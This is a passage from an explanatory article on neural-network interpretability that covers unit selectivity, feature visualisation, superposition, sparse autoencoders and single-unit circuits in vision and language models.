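Gale and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest informedness, a measure that does not depend on how rare the class is. A stricter threshold would have given fewer false alarms and more misses. They accept that the meaning of "object detector" is partly a matter of definition, and suggest that a moderate standard might require a unit to respond to most images of an object, and to respond to it more often than to anything else. At the thresholds they chose, at least 96 per cent of the images that activated each unit belonged to other classes.

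A more serious limitation is that Gale and colleagues tested units only against ImageNet's own classes, whereas Zhou and colleagues' raters could name any theme they saw. A perfect wheel unit would fail the class-based test because wheels appear in many classes, and a perfect dog unit would fail because ImageNet divides dogs into breeds. The study is good evidence that AlexNet has no hidden units for ImageNet classes, but much weaker evidence about units for parts or broader categories.

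A smaller test treated school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses as one class. Gale and colleagues took the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" in each of three networks and showed it 100,000 photographs, 300 of them of buses. The 100 photographs that activated each unit most strongly included no buses for the unit in GoogLeNet (a 2014 classifier) trained on objects, 27 for the one in GoogLeNet trained on scenes, and 53 for the one in VGG-16. Another unit in the object-trained GoogLeNet had a lower IoU but 58 buses in its top 100, so IoU did not reliably pick out the best unit. A random 100 photographs would contain fewer than one bus on average. The best of these units therefore responded to something closely connected with buses, though none responded to buses alone.

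### What people saw in computed images

Gale and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise what a unit responds to from images made by activation maximisation. They generated 100 images for each of 3,299 AlexNet units and showed each set to five or six volunteers, who said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and named it if so.

In the last convolutional layer, at least 80 per cent of the volunteers saw a common object for only 4.3 per cent of units (11 of 256). The figure was 3.1 per cent in the next layer and 59 per cent in the output layer. When volunteers agreed on an object in the output layer, it matched the unit's class 95 per cent of the time. In the last convolutional layer, the agreed object matched the class of the photograph that activated the unit most strongly only 34 per cent of the time.

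These figures are much lower than those of Zhou and colleagues, whose raters could interpret most units in the same layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. But Zhou and colleagues used photographs and counted colours, textures and materials, while Gale and colleagues used computed images and told their volunteers to answer "no" if they saw only those features. The low figures therefore show that few units have a computed image with an obvious object in it. The other units may still be interpretable.

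### Where localist units do appear

Perfectly selective units do exist in smaller networks. The short-term memory networks of Bowers, Vankov and colleagues contained units for single letters or words, with no overlap between the activations for that letter or word and those for anything else. These units appeared only when the network had to recall several words in a row, not when it learned words one at a time. This supports Bowers's explanation of why selective units develop.

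Localist units can also develop in networks that don't have to hold several things at once. The networks in Gale and colleagues' 2018 study developed them while processing one string of digits at a time. Each string had 500 digits, with a block of 50 ones shared by the whole class and random digits elsewhere. More localist units appeared when there were fewer examples to learn or fewer ones in the random part, both of which made the shared block a more useful shortcut. When the researchers switched randomly chosen digits in the block to zero, localist units became rarer, and they disappeared once about 40 per cent of the block had been switched. The networks still classified every string correctly, so they did not need localist units to do the task.

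The 2020 study found no localist units in the three AlexNet layers it examined, although the 2018 study had predicted some in deep classifiers. It suggests two possible reasons, which are that AlexNet only has to identify one image at a time and that it is far larger than the networks with localist units. The number of test images probably matters too. Strict selectivity allows no exceptions, so a single mislabelled picture could make an otherwise perfect unit fail, and separating 1,241 butterflies from 720,000 other photographs is much harder than separating 50 strings from 450 others.

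Training choices also have some effect in larger vision models. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that dropout made units' concepts clearer and produced more units with the same concept. This fits the 2018 finding that very high dropout gave small networks several localist units per class. But the 2025 measures use example images for each unit, so a unit with a clear concept could still have many false alarms.

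### Can people predict a unit's response?

Another way to test an explanation is to ask people to use it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people nine images that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and nine that activated it least. The participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel more, so guessing would be right half the time.

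The ten participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time when shown computed images as examples. With photographs they reached 92 per cent and answered almost four seconds faster on average. In a second experiment, 23 people scored 72 per cent with computed images and 91 per cent with photographs. Experts did no better than beginners. People without any examples were close to chance, so computed images did help, but photographs, the simpler method, helped more. The new photographs came from the two extremes of the channel's range, which made the task as easy as possible.

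*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the test to 767 units in nine models, with more than 1,900 participants. When the examples were photographs, participants were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model. Newer and more accurate models were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet.

The researchers then made the task harder for two of the models by choosing new photographs from less extreme parts of each unit's range, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs and nearly to chance when they were computed images. In a set of 50,000 pictures, the 99th percentile is roughly the 500th strongest, close to the threshold in the school bus example. So people could often tell what a unit's strongest images had in common, but this did not help them much with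 images ranked only slightly lower.

Even the 80 per cent is partly due to the design of the test. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the test for two of the models but replaced the strongest examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. People were still right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, a newer design that divides an image into patches. They could rule out the photograph that looked like the weakest examples without knowing what the unit responds to. ResNet-50 had seemed easier to understand because its original score was 83 per cent, against 80 for the transformer. But the strongest examples improved people's scores by 26 points for the transformer and only 23 for ResNet-50.

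Colin and colleagues designed a new test in which people click on the part of a photograph where they expect an entry from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary to respond. Because it doesn't test single units, it cannot update the 2020 results on unit selectivity, but it does show that confidence is a poor guide to understanding. Among six vision transformers, people felt surest about what they saw in DINOv2, a model trained without labels, but their clicks were least accurate for that model. Leavitt and Morcos had warned in 2020 that a striking picture can make people feel they understand a network whether or not the picture represents it faithfully.

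### Manipulated images

Someone with access to a network can change a unit's computed image almost without changing how the network handles photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a small circuit that does this. It starts with a unit $F$ for feathers, a unit $D$ for doughnuts and a classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a computed image. With a very large constant $k$, the circuit amounts to

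$$A = \max(0,\; D - kE) + \max(0,\; F - k(1 - E))$$

For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so the first term becomes zero and $A$ equals the feather activation. For a computed image, $E$ is 0, so $A$ equals the doughnut activation. Activation maximisation starts from noise, which the classifier already recognises as artificial, so it raises the doughnut activation and ends with a picture of a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues used the same method to make units' computed images show the *Mona Lisa*. Changing the computed images for the whole output layer reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

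Few people would build such a circuit, but computed images also have problems in ordinary networks. Geirhos and colleagues computed images for the output units of an unmodified GoogLeNet and compared the network's activations for these images with its activations for photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, activations for a computed cat image were no more similar to those for cat photographs than activations for photographs of other classes were. The similarity increased only in the last third. A person may therefore recognise a cat in a computed image that the network processes differently from photographs of cats.

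Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can learn from the images that activate a unit most and least. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10. Someone who always guesses 5 for a new image will never be wrong by more than 5. If nothing else is known about the network, seeing the two extreme images and their activations cannot guarantee a smaller error, because many different units share the same extremes but respond differently to other images. Seeing them cannot even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image's activation is closer to 0 or to 10.

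This result describes the worst case, and people in Borowski and colleagues' experiments did learn something from computed images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using such images to form hypotheses about a unit but not to confirm them, and always looking at photographs too. They advise regulators not to rely on computed images when auditing a model that someone else has trained. Photographs are not a complete safeguard either, because other researchers have found ways to manipulate which ones activate a unit most.

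## Why would a network spread concepts across units?

One unit in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give it as an example of a polysemantic unit. This is puzzling because the network is trained to tell objects apart, and a later layer that relied on this unit alone would confuse cats with cars.

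The best-known explanation is superposition, the proposal that a layer stores more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea in *Zoom In* with a circuit (a group of units and the weights between them) from the same network. A feature for cars appeared to spread into several units for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a pattern over the dog units, from which later units could recover it.

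### Three features on two units

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied the idea in networks small enough to understand completely, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, write the model in one line:

$$\hat{x} = \max(0,\; W^\top W x + b)$$

The list $x$ records how strongly each feature is present. Multiplying it by $W$ gives the activations of the units, which are fewer than the features. Each column of $W$ is one feature's direction, the amounts by which that feature raises or lowers each unit's activation. Multiplying the activations by $W^\top$ reads the features back by measuring how far the activations point along each direction. The constants $b$ shift these readouts, and the last step replaces negative readouts with zero. Elhage and colleagues trained $W$ and $b$ to bring the result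 as close as possible to the original list.

The smallest useful case has two units and three features, say a cat face, a lamp and a car front. If two of the features get a unit each, nothing is left for the third. The alternative is to set the three directions 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a wheel. With the constants at zero, this gives:

| Present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readouts (cat, lamp, car) | After the cut at zero |
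|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cat** | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| **Lamp** | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| **Car** | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| **Cat and lamp** | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| **All three** | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single feature perfectly. It recovers two simultaneous features at half strength each, but three cancel out, giving the same result as an empty picture. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same three directions for red, green and blue light. A dark red and a medium salmon produce identical activations, because salmon contains all three colours and equal amounts of them cancel out.

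In this arrangement, unit 2 is positive only for lamps, so a researcher who looked at its strongest images would call it a lamp unit. But unit 2 also helps identify cars. Without it, lamps and cars would be indistinguishable because both leave unit 1 at −0.5, while cats would be unaffected.

These axes are also arbitrary. If all three directions turn by 60 degrees, unit 1 has an activation of 0.5 for cats, 0.5 for cars and −1 for lamps. It is now a cat-and-car unit, but the angles between the directions haven't changed, so the readouts haven't either. If a unit is mixed because of superposition, the choice of features that share it is nearly accidental, and we can't learn anything about cats or cars from their pairing.

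Sharing pays only if the features are rare. Suppose each one is fully present with probability $p$, independently of the others. If two features have their own units, the best guess for the third is its average, $p$, and the average squared error is $p(1-p)$. For the three overlapping directions it is

$$1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$$

The two errors are equal when each feature is present a third of the time ($p = 1/3$). If each is present 1 per cent of the time, using overlapping directions makes the error about 65 times smaller than ignoring the third feature does. If each is present half the time, overlapping directions more than double the error, so the network does better to represent two features well and ignore the third.

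The features have to be sparse, but a unit that takes part in a thousand rare features could still be active for a large share of inputs. Judged by its activations alone, it may look like part of a dense code.

### How many features fit in a layer?

Ivanitskiy and colleagues worked out when such a code is sure to succeed. They simplified the problem by treating each feature as either present or absent, and asking only which features are present. By that standard, the code with three directions succeeds when any two features are present and fails only when all three are.

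Once there are more features than units, some directions must overlap. If $n$ directions of length one share $d$ units, the largest overlap between any two is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}$$

This limit is 0.5 for three features on two units, exactly the overlap in the example, but only 0.03 for 10,000 features on 1,000 units. Large layers therefore have much more room for sharing, although for some combinations of sizes no arrangement reaches the limit.

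Small overlaps still add up when many features are present. With overlaps of 0.03 and 17 features present, the readout of an absent feature can reach 17 × 0.03 = 0.51 in the worst case, while the readout of a present one can fall to 1 − 16 × 0.03 = 0.52. A threshold between these values, which the model sets with a negative constant $b$, still separates present features from absent ones. With 18 features present, no threshold can separate them in the worst case.

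For the best-spread directions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the number of features that can safely be present at once grows with the square root of the number of units. If the features present are a random selection, the number can grow faster, in proportion to $d / \log n$, because some overlaps are positive and others negative, and they largely cancel. A layer with a hundred times as many units could handle about ten times as many features at once in the worst case, and nearly a hundred times as many in a typical one.

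The theorems show that superposition can work and how sparse the features must be. They assume that activations are sums of a few feature directions, so they are not evidence that a trained network uses such a code. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite earlier findings as evidence that trained networks do. In one, the list of numbers that represents the word "tie" in language software is roughly the sum of a direction for clothing, a direction for competition records and some weaker ones.

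### Mixed units without superposition

A network can benefit from mixing features even when superposition is impossible. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training language models in which very few units, in the extreme case only one, could be active at a time, but the units still responded to mixtures of features.

They explain why with a single unit that is either on or off. The text contains four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, and a different word follows each. The training error is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct word. If the unit is on only for A, the model can give the correct word a probability of 1 in A, but it has to split the probability among three words the rest of the time. Its error is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit is on for both A and B, the model always has to split the probability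 between two words, and its error is ln 2, or about 0.69. The mixed unit does better because halving the options every time reduces the error more than settling one case in four.

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, suggests another reason. A unit that responds to both "late" and "party" might represent what the two mean in combination, as in "fashionably late". Claflin's evidence comes from a method that approximates a language model's activations with a list of features. Adding a component that combines the features reduced the error of the approximation by 41 per cent. This is weak support for the idea that units store relationships, because nearly all the benefit came from plain weighted sums. On a measure of how much the approximation disturbs the model's predictions, weighted sums alone removed 50.9 per cent of the error, and interactions between features raised this only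 to 51.9 per cent.

So a mixed unit is not by itself a sign of superposition. Stronger evidence would be the hidden directions themselves.

### Searching for the hidden directions

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It receives a layer's activations $h$ and computes a longer list of numbers $f$, most of them zero. From these it has to rebuild the activations:

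$$f = \max(0,\; W_e(h - b_d) + b_e) \qquad \hat{h} = b_d + f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + \dots$$

Each $d_i$ is a dictionary entry, a direction of length one in the space of activations, and $f_i$ is the amount of that entry in the current input. Training adjusts the weights $W_e$ and the constants $b_d$ and $b_e$ along with the entries. It minimises the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat{h}$, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of all the $f$'s.

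The penalty favours the directions of features over those of the units. A lamp in the earlier example produces activations of −0.5 and 0.87. A dictionary whose entries point along the two units, in either direction, needs two entries to rebuild this, with a penalty of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37. A single entry along the lamp's own direction can rebuild it with a penalty of 1. As long as lamps usually appear without cats or cars, training should turn an entry towards that direction, even without any labels for lamps.

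Bricken and colleagues applied this to a language model with a single layer of 512 units, using activations from 8 billion positions in text. One unit responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries. In the one they studied most closely, which had 4,096, the typical entry was easier to interpret than the units. They avoided more powerful search methods because these might recover features that the model's own layers, which only compute weighted sums and set negative results to zero, could never extract.

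Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) moved on to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They took activations from the middle of its residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million entries, but 65 per cent of these were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). On average, fewer than 300 entries were active at once. The activations rebuilt from the dictionary accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the originals, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained.

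### A grandmother cell in different coordinates?

One entry in that dictionary responds to mentions and descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on text. In this way, it resembles the brain cell that responded to both Halle Berry's face and her written name.

The activations of the entries and the original numbers encode much the same information, but the entries can be localist for the bridge, in Page's sense, while the original numbers are distributed. Similarly, one layer of the 1981 reading model was localist for letters and distributed for words. A defender of grandmother cells could fairly say that the bridge has its own axis, though that axis doesn't correspond to a single unit in the original network.

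But a cell in someone's hippocampus exists whether or not anyone records from it, whereas the bridge entry belongs to a network that researchers added later. The language model itself contains only the direction. This difference matters less than it may seem, because a later unit with suitable weights can read a direction as easily as a single number. We also have less reason to expect individual numbers in the residual stream to be special, since no function cuts each of them off at zero.

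The size of the dictionary is a more serious difference, because researchers choose it. The entry for the Golden Gate Bridge came from the largest of three dictionaries. The smallest, with about a million entries, had an entry for monuments and popular tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts tend to need a larger dictionary before they get an entry. This raises Plaut and McClelland's question about toast again. A still larger dictionary might have separate entries for the bridge in fog and the bridge at sunset, and nothing in the language model shows which size is right. The bridge entry is good evidence that the model's activations contain a direction for the bridge, but much weaker evidence that the model works with a fixed list of concepts that includes the bridge.

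### The same scores from untrained networks

If autoencoders find what a network has learned, they should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to about 7 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on the original models and on versions with their weights replaced by random numbers.

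A language model then wrote an explanation for each of 100 randomly chosen entries per autoencoder. To score an explanation, the researchers highlighted words correctly in some sample texts and wrongly in others, and the language model had to use the explanation to pick out the correctly highlighted texts. In the larger Pythia models, explanations for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. The gap was clearer in the smallest models, which agrees with what Bricken and colleagues had found in their single-layer model.

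The scores fell nearly to chance in a control where each word got a new random list of numbers every time it appeared, so they were not meaningless. An ordinary random network treats a word the same way each time. That is enough for an autoencoder to find an entry for "bridge" as a string of letters, and such an entry is very easy to explain.

Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each entry. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract concepts. In the random networks, most entries responded to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers.

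The objection therefore refutes the common argument that autoencoders must have found a network's features because their entries are easy to explain, but it does not rule out the best individual cases. A photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and a written description of it share no tokens, so an entry that responds to both must depend on something the model learned.

### A second look at InceptionV1

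In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped introduce superposition, withdrew the original evidence for it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, he argues that the circuit in which "car" spread into dog units was misread. For superposition, a network must both store a feature in a pattern over other units and read it back. Cammarata found that no later unit read this pattern back. He says it was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published another.

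*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press account of the essay, reports that Cammarata now thinks the "dog" units detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, which can be cars as well as dogs. The units had looked like dog units because InceptionV1's training pictures contained far more dogs than cars, so activation maximisation tended to produce a picture of a dog.

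高 explains the cat-and-car unit similarly, as a detector of V-shaped outlines, such as a fox's pointed face, a jet of flame or the spray from a fireboat. Round things, such as balls and wheels, push its total in the negative direction, which earlier researchers had not examined.

"V-shaped outline" is a better label than "cat or car" if it predicts responses to new pictures. The fox and the fireboat are some evidence for it, because we wouldn't expect either from a cat-and-car unit. But a common theme is easy to find after the fact, as with Aniston and Kudrow. A convincing test would show the unit V shapes with no animal or car in them, and cats and cars whose outlines are not V-shaped, and measure how often the label predicts the response correctly.

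Cammarata's broader evidence comes from retrained versions of InceptionV1. In the original, almost no units in the last layer were easy to interpret. He added later design improvements that help deep layers learn, kept the network's size and training pictures the same, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the units in that layer became easy to interpret. If the same number of units is enough in a better design, a shortage of units cannot explain why the original layer was so hard to interpret. Cammarata blames faults in the old design, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools, which made those layers look harder to interpret than they were.

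The comparison is well designed, but "easily interpretable" is a subjective judgement about pictures, and people's confidence in such judgements was a poor guide for DINOv2. No one has yet tested whether volunteers can predict how units in Cammarata's modernised network respond, and earlier successors to GoogLeNet did no better than GoogLeNet on that kind of test.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes itself as a working hypothesis and extends the same argument to language models. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) includes two sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Hilton could be right even if Cammarata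 is right about InceptionV1, because Hilton's point is about how much work remains.

### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata accepts that units respond to several things. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a unit acquires new responses during training, each building on an earlier one. One unit in a language model at first detected the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the unit polysemantic.

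高 gives an example with pictures. A unit might first respond to yellow rapeseed flowers, then also to other yellow things, to round things, and to whatever else appears in fields of flowers, including dogs. It might eventually respond to broccoli. Each step is reasonable, but dogs and broccoli are linked only through the steps between them.

Concept cells that respond to two people may have a similar history, if Arruda and Quian Quiroga are right that the pairs come from learning. A cell's response to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda would then reflect what the person being recorded knows, whereas under superposition the pairing would have almost nothing to do with that knowledge.

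Recursive generalization does not imply grandmother cells. A unit that responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself" is not single-purpose by Bowers's definition, and a V-shape unit that helps to represent foxes, flames and cars is part of a distributed code by Hinton and colleagues' definition. Cammarata's units resemble Barlow's cardinal cells in that each has a describable function, but few represent a whole object on their own. Recursive generalization and superposition differ in how they explain why particular things share a unit.

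The idea may explain too much. A person can connect almost any two things with enough steps, so a plausible link between flowers and broccoli proves little by itself. A useful control would be to give people pairs of randomly chosen inputs, tell them that one unit responds to both, and count how often they can find an equally plausible link.

### Telling the explanations apart

A more direct check is to look at how a unit changed during training. If "diy" was a step on the way to "do it yourself", copies of the model saved during training should show the unit responding to "iy" first, "diy" next and the full phrase last. If unrelated features share the unit, they could appear in any order, and the links between them need not have existed. Cammarata reports that every unit he checked developed in the expected way.

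Training the same design again from a different random start would also help. The two-unit example worked equally well however its directions were rotated, so superposition gives no reason for cats to share a unit with cars every time. A preference for grouping features that rarely occur together would rule out some groupings but leave many. If the same unusual groupings keep appearing in new networks, the things in them probably have something in common.

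Cammarata has tried a third approach, removing units. Across versions of the modernised InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of 300, he found that smaller networks used coarser categories. For example, one unit responded to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate units for specific kinds. He found no sign that the small networks combined unrelated things in the same unit. In an extreme case, he cut one early layer from 480 units to 10 and trained the network from scratch. All ten units were still easy to interpret. One responded to curves and loops in general, while the original layer had about ten units for curves at different angles.

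This result is not strong evidence against superposition, because the theory does not clearly predict a different one for that layer. If 480 features had to share ten units, some pair would overlap by at least 0.31, and by the worst-case arithmetic above the network could safely represent only two features at once. A small patch of a photograph often contains several edges, colours and textures. Features that common are poorly suited to superposition, so it is more efficient to merge some and drop others. A fairer test would reduce the number of units in a later layer, where the features are rare things such as fireboats and pianos. The networks of different sizes come closer to that test, and their coarse car units are better evidence for Cammarata's view.

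The best evidence for superposition would be the missing second half of the circuit, found in a trained network. The weights into a later unit would have to combine several units that have other functions to recover a feature that none of them represents alone. Switching off the later unit should then affect the recovered feature but leave the other functions intact.

Such a circuit may be easier to find in some parts of a network than in others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects language models to compress features in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons that do much of the computing between reads of the stream, because the stream has a greater need for compression and leftover overlaps do more harm where the network computes with them. With overlaps of 0.03 and 25 features present, a readout typically picks up a stray signal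 of about 0.15, and errors would build up if every layer added that much noise. On this view, it made sense for Templeton and colleagues to search the residual stream for hidden directions and for Cammarata to expect legible units outside it.

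## Does each unit in a language model have one job?

A language model produces text by predicting one token at a time. For each token so far, it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention blocks bring in information from the lists of earlier tokens. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks work on each token's list separately. They hold about two thirds of the weights in the models that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. Most research on single units in language models is about those in the MLP blocks.

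### Readers and writers

An MLP unit computes an activation from the running list $x$, then adds that much of a fixed list of numbers, $w_j$, back to $x$:

$$a_j = f(r_j \cdot x + b_j) \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x + a_1w_1 + a_2w_2 + \dots$$

The first formula is the usual weighted sum, with the reading weights in $r_j$, but $f$ is a smooth version of the function that replaces negative totals with zero. (The formulas omit an earlier step that rescales $x$.) After training, $w_j$ is fixed, so the text affects how much a unit writes but not what it writes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a unit as a "context-gated steering vector".

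Suppose the running list has only two numbers, and the model scores "Austin" by adding them and "Dallas" by subtracting the second from the first. A unit that writes (0, 0.5) multiplied by its activation adds (0, 2) to the list when its activation is 4. If no later layer interferes, this raises the score for "Austin" by 2 and lowers the score for "Dallas" by 2.

Many newer models, including the Llama and Qwen models discussed below, have gated units, which read the list twice:

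$$a_j = \text{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x) \times (u_j \cdot x)$$

SiLU is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The first factor therefore works as a gate, and when the gate is open, the second factor determines the sign of the activation. If the two readings are 4 and −2, the activation is about −7.9, and the unit subtracts its fixed list instead of adding it. A gated unit can therefore have opposite effects depending on the sign of its activation.

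This gives two ways to label a unit, by what triggers it or by what it writes. Researchers find the triggers as they do in vision models, by looking at the inputs that activate the unit most. They can find what it writes by calculating which tokens' scores it would raise. Gurnee and colleagues did this for units that respond to the punctuation at the end of a sentence. These units raised the scores of most capitalized tokens and lowered those of most others. The exceptions included "amazon" and "wordpress", so the units probably also help the model write web addresses, where a lower-case name often follows a full stop.

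That calculation ignores everything later layers do with the written numbers. The J-lens, a method from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), accounts for those layers. It calculates how small changes to the running list at one layer affect what comes later, then averages this over many positions in text. The average gives each layer one fixed translation from numbers into tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, warn that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. They got more reliable results by sorting activations into clusters and mostly discarding the clusters that gave poor readings.

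### The pessimistic years

In 2023, single units in language models seemed nearly impossible to interpret. An OpenAI project started by Cammarata found about 1.7 per cent of units interpretable, by its most generous measure. In the single-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median unit scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. This view was still standard in October 2025, when the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* called individual units "inherently entangled".

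Gurnee and colleagues had found more mixed results. They searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, for more than 100 features, such as the language of a text or the tense of a verb. For each feature, they trained simple classifiers that could use a limited number of units, in the strictest case only one.

The early layers contained many mixed units. These layers have to recognise phrases such as "social security", which mean something different from their separate words. Many units distinguished such a phrase from its parts almost perfectly, but in a larger sample of text they also responded to many different phrases. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", and its 20 strongest examples left out most of this variety. Adding up the activations of three mixed units, however, separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination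 of tokens in the sample. Two-word phrases are well suited to sharing units because only one can end at each token, so a unit never has to represent two at once.

Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition among the units of a real language model. It resembles the first half of the circuit that Cammarata says nobody has found. But the researchers added up the three activations themselves, and their result doesn't show that any later unit does the same.

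The middle layers contained much cleaner units. One responded almost only to French text. Another responded to the word "return" in programs written in Go, but not in other programming languages. Fixing a French unit at zero in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 units, increased the loss (the average error in predicting the next token) on French text by 8 per cent and hardly affected other text. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 units, removing one such unit increased the loss on French by only 0.2 per cent, so a unit with a clear job can be almost dispensable.

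Gurnee and colleagues did not consider even these units proven cases. The French unit also responded to French names in other languages, and a unit could have a second trigger too rare to appear in a random sample of text. One unit detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section titles, which were too rare in the test data to affect the score.

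### Circuits of 200 units

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the common belief that researchers need a sparse autoencoder to break a model's computation into a small number of parts. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb should be "does" rather than "do", because the subject is "athlete".

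From 300 pairs of sentences, they estimated how much each unit affected the gap between the scores of the right verb and the wrong one. They kept the units with the largest effects as the circuit, fixed every other unit at its average activation, and measured the gap again on 40 new pairs. If $m$ is the average gap, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

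where "nothing" means that all the units are fixed at their averages. If the gap is 5 points for the whole model, 1 for nothing and 4.6 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 3.6 ÷ 4 = 0.9. In a second test, they fixed the circuit's own units and left the others alone. If the circuit is complete, this should reduce the gap to what it is with nothing.

About 200 units were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, counting the same unit at two tokens as two. Circuits made of autoencoder entries were no smaller. Earlier studies reached a different conclusion partly because they examined the output of the MLP block, which sums the contributions of all its units. Circuits built from the numbers in that sum had to be about 100 times larger. This fits the earlier argument about rotation, because no function acts separately on each number in the sum. Arora and colleagues also used a better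 method for estimating a unit's effect, which closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

A small circuit could consist of 200 mixed units, so this experiment alone does not establish that units have one job each. To test whether they do, Arora and colleagues examined how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 units that substantially affected the answer. From these they picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions were especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups, for capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital and saying "Austin".

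They checked the groups by multiplying the units' activations by a constant, a method called steering. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's answer in the way they expected from the labels. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model answered with the capital of another state. Steering the sixth group, for states, did not change the top answer. However, choosing 23 units for their meaningful descriptions makes clear results more likely and leaves 234 others unexplained.

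Steering a single unit in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions of this kind, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

### One main job

In October 2026, Cammarata estimated how common such units are by auditing Qwen3-32B. Cammarata treated the positive and negative signs of each unit's activation separately, because the two can do different jobs in a gated unit. About 90 per cent of these signs had one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and between 2 and 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

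The 90 per cent figure applies to signs, so it doesn't mean that 90 per cent of units have one job. A unit with one job for each sign has two jobs, and Bowers's definition counts it as single-purpose only if both concern the same concept. Two jobs on opposite signs are less of a problem than two on the same sign, though, because later layers can distinguish adding from subtracting.

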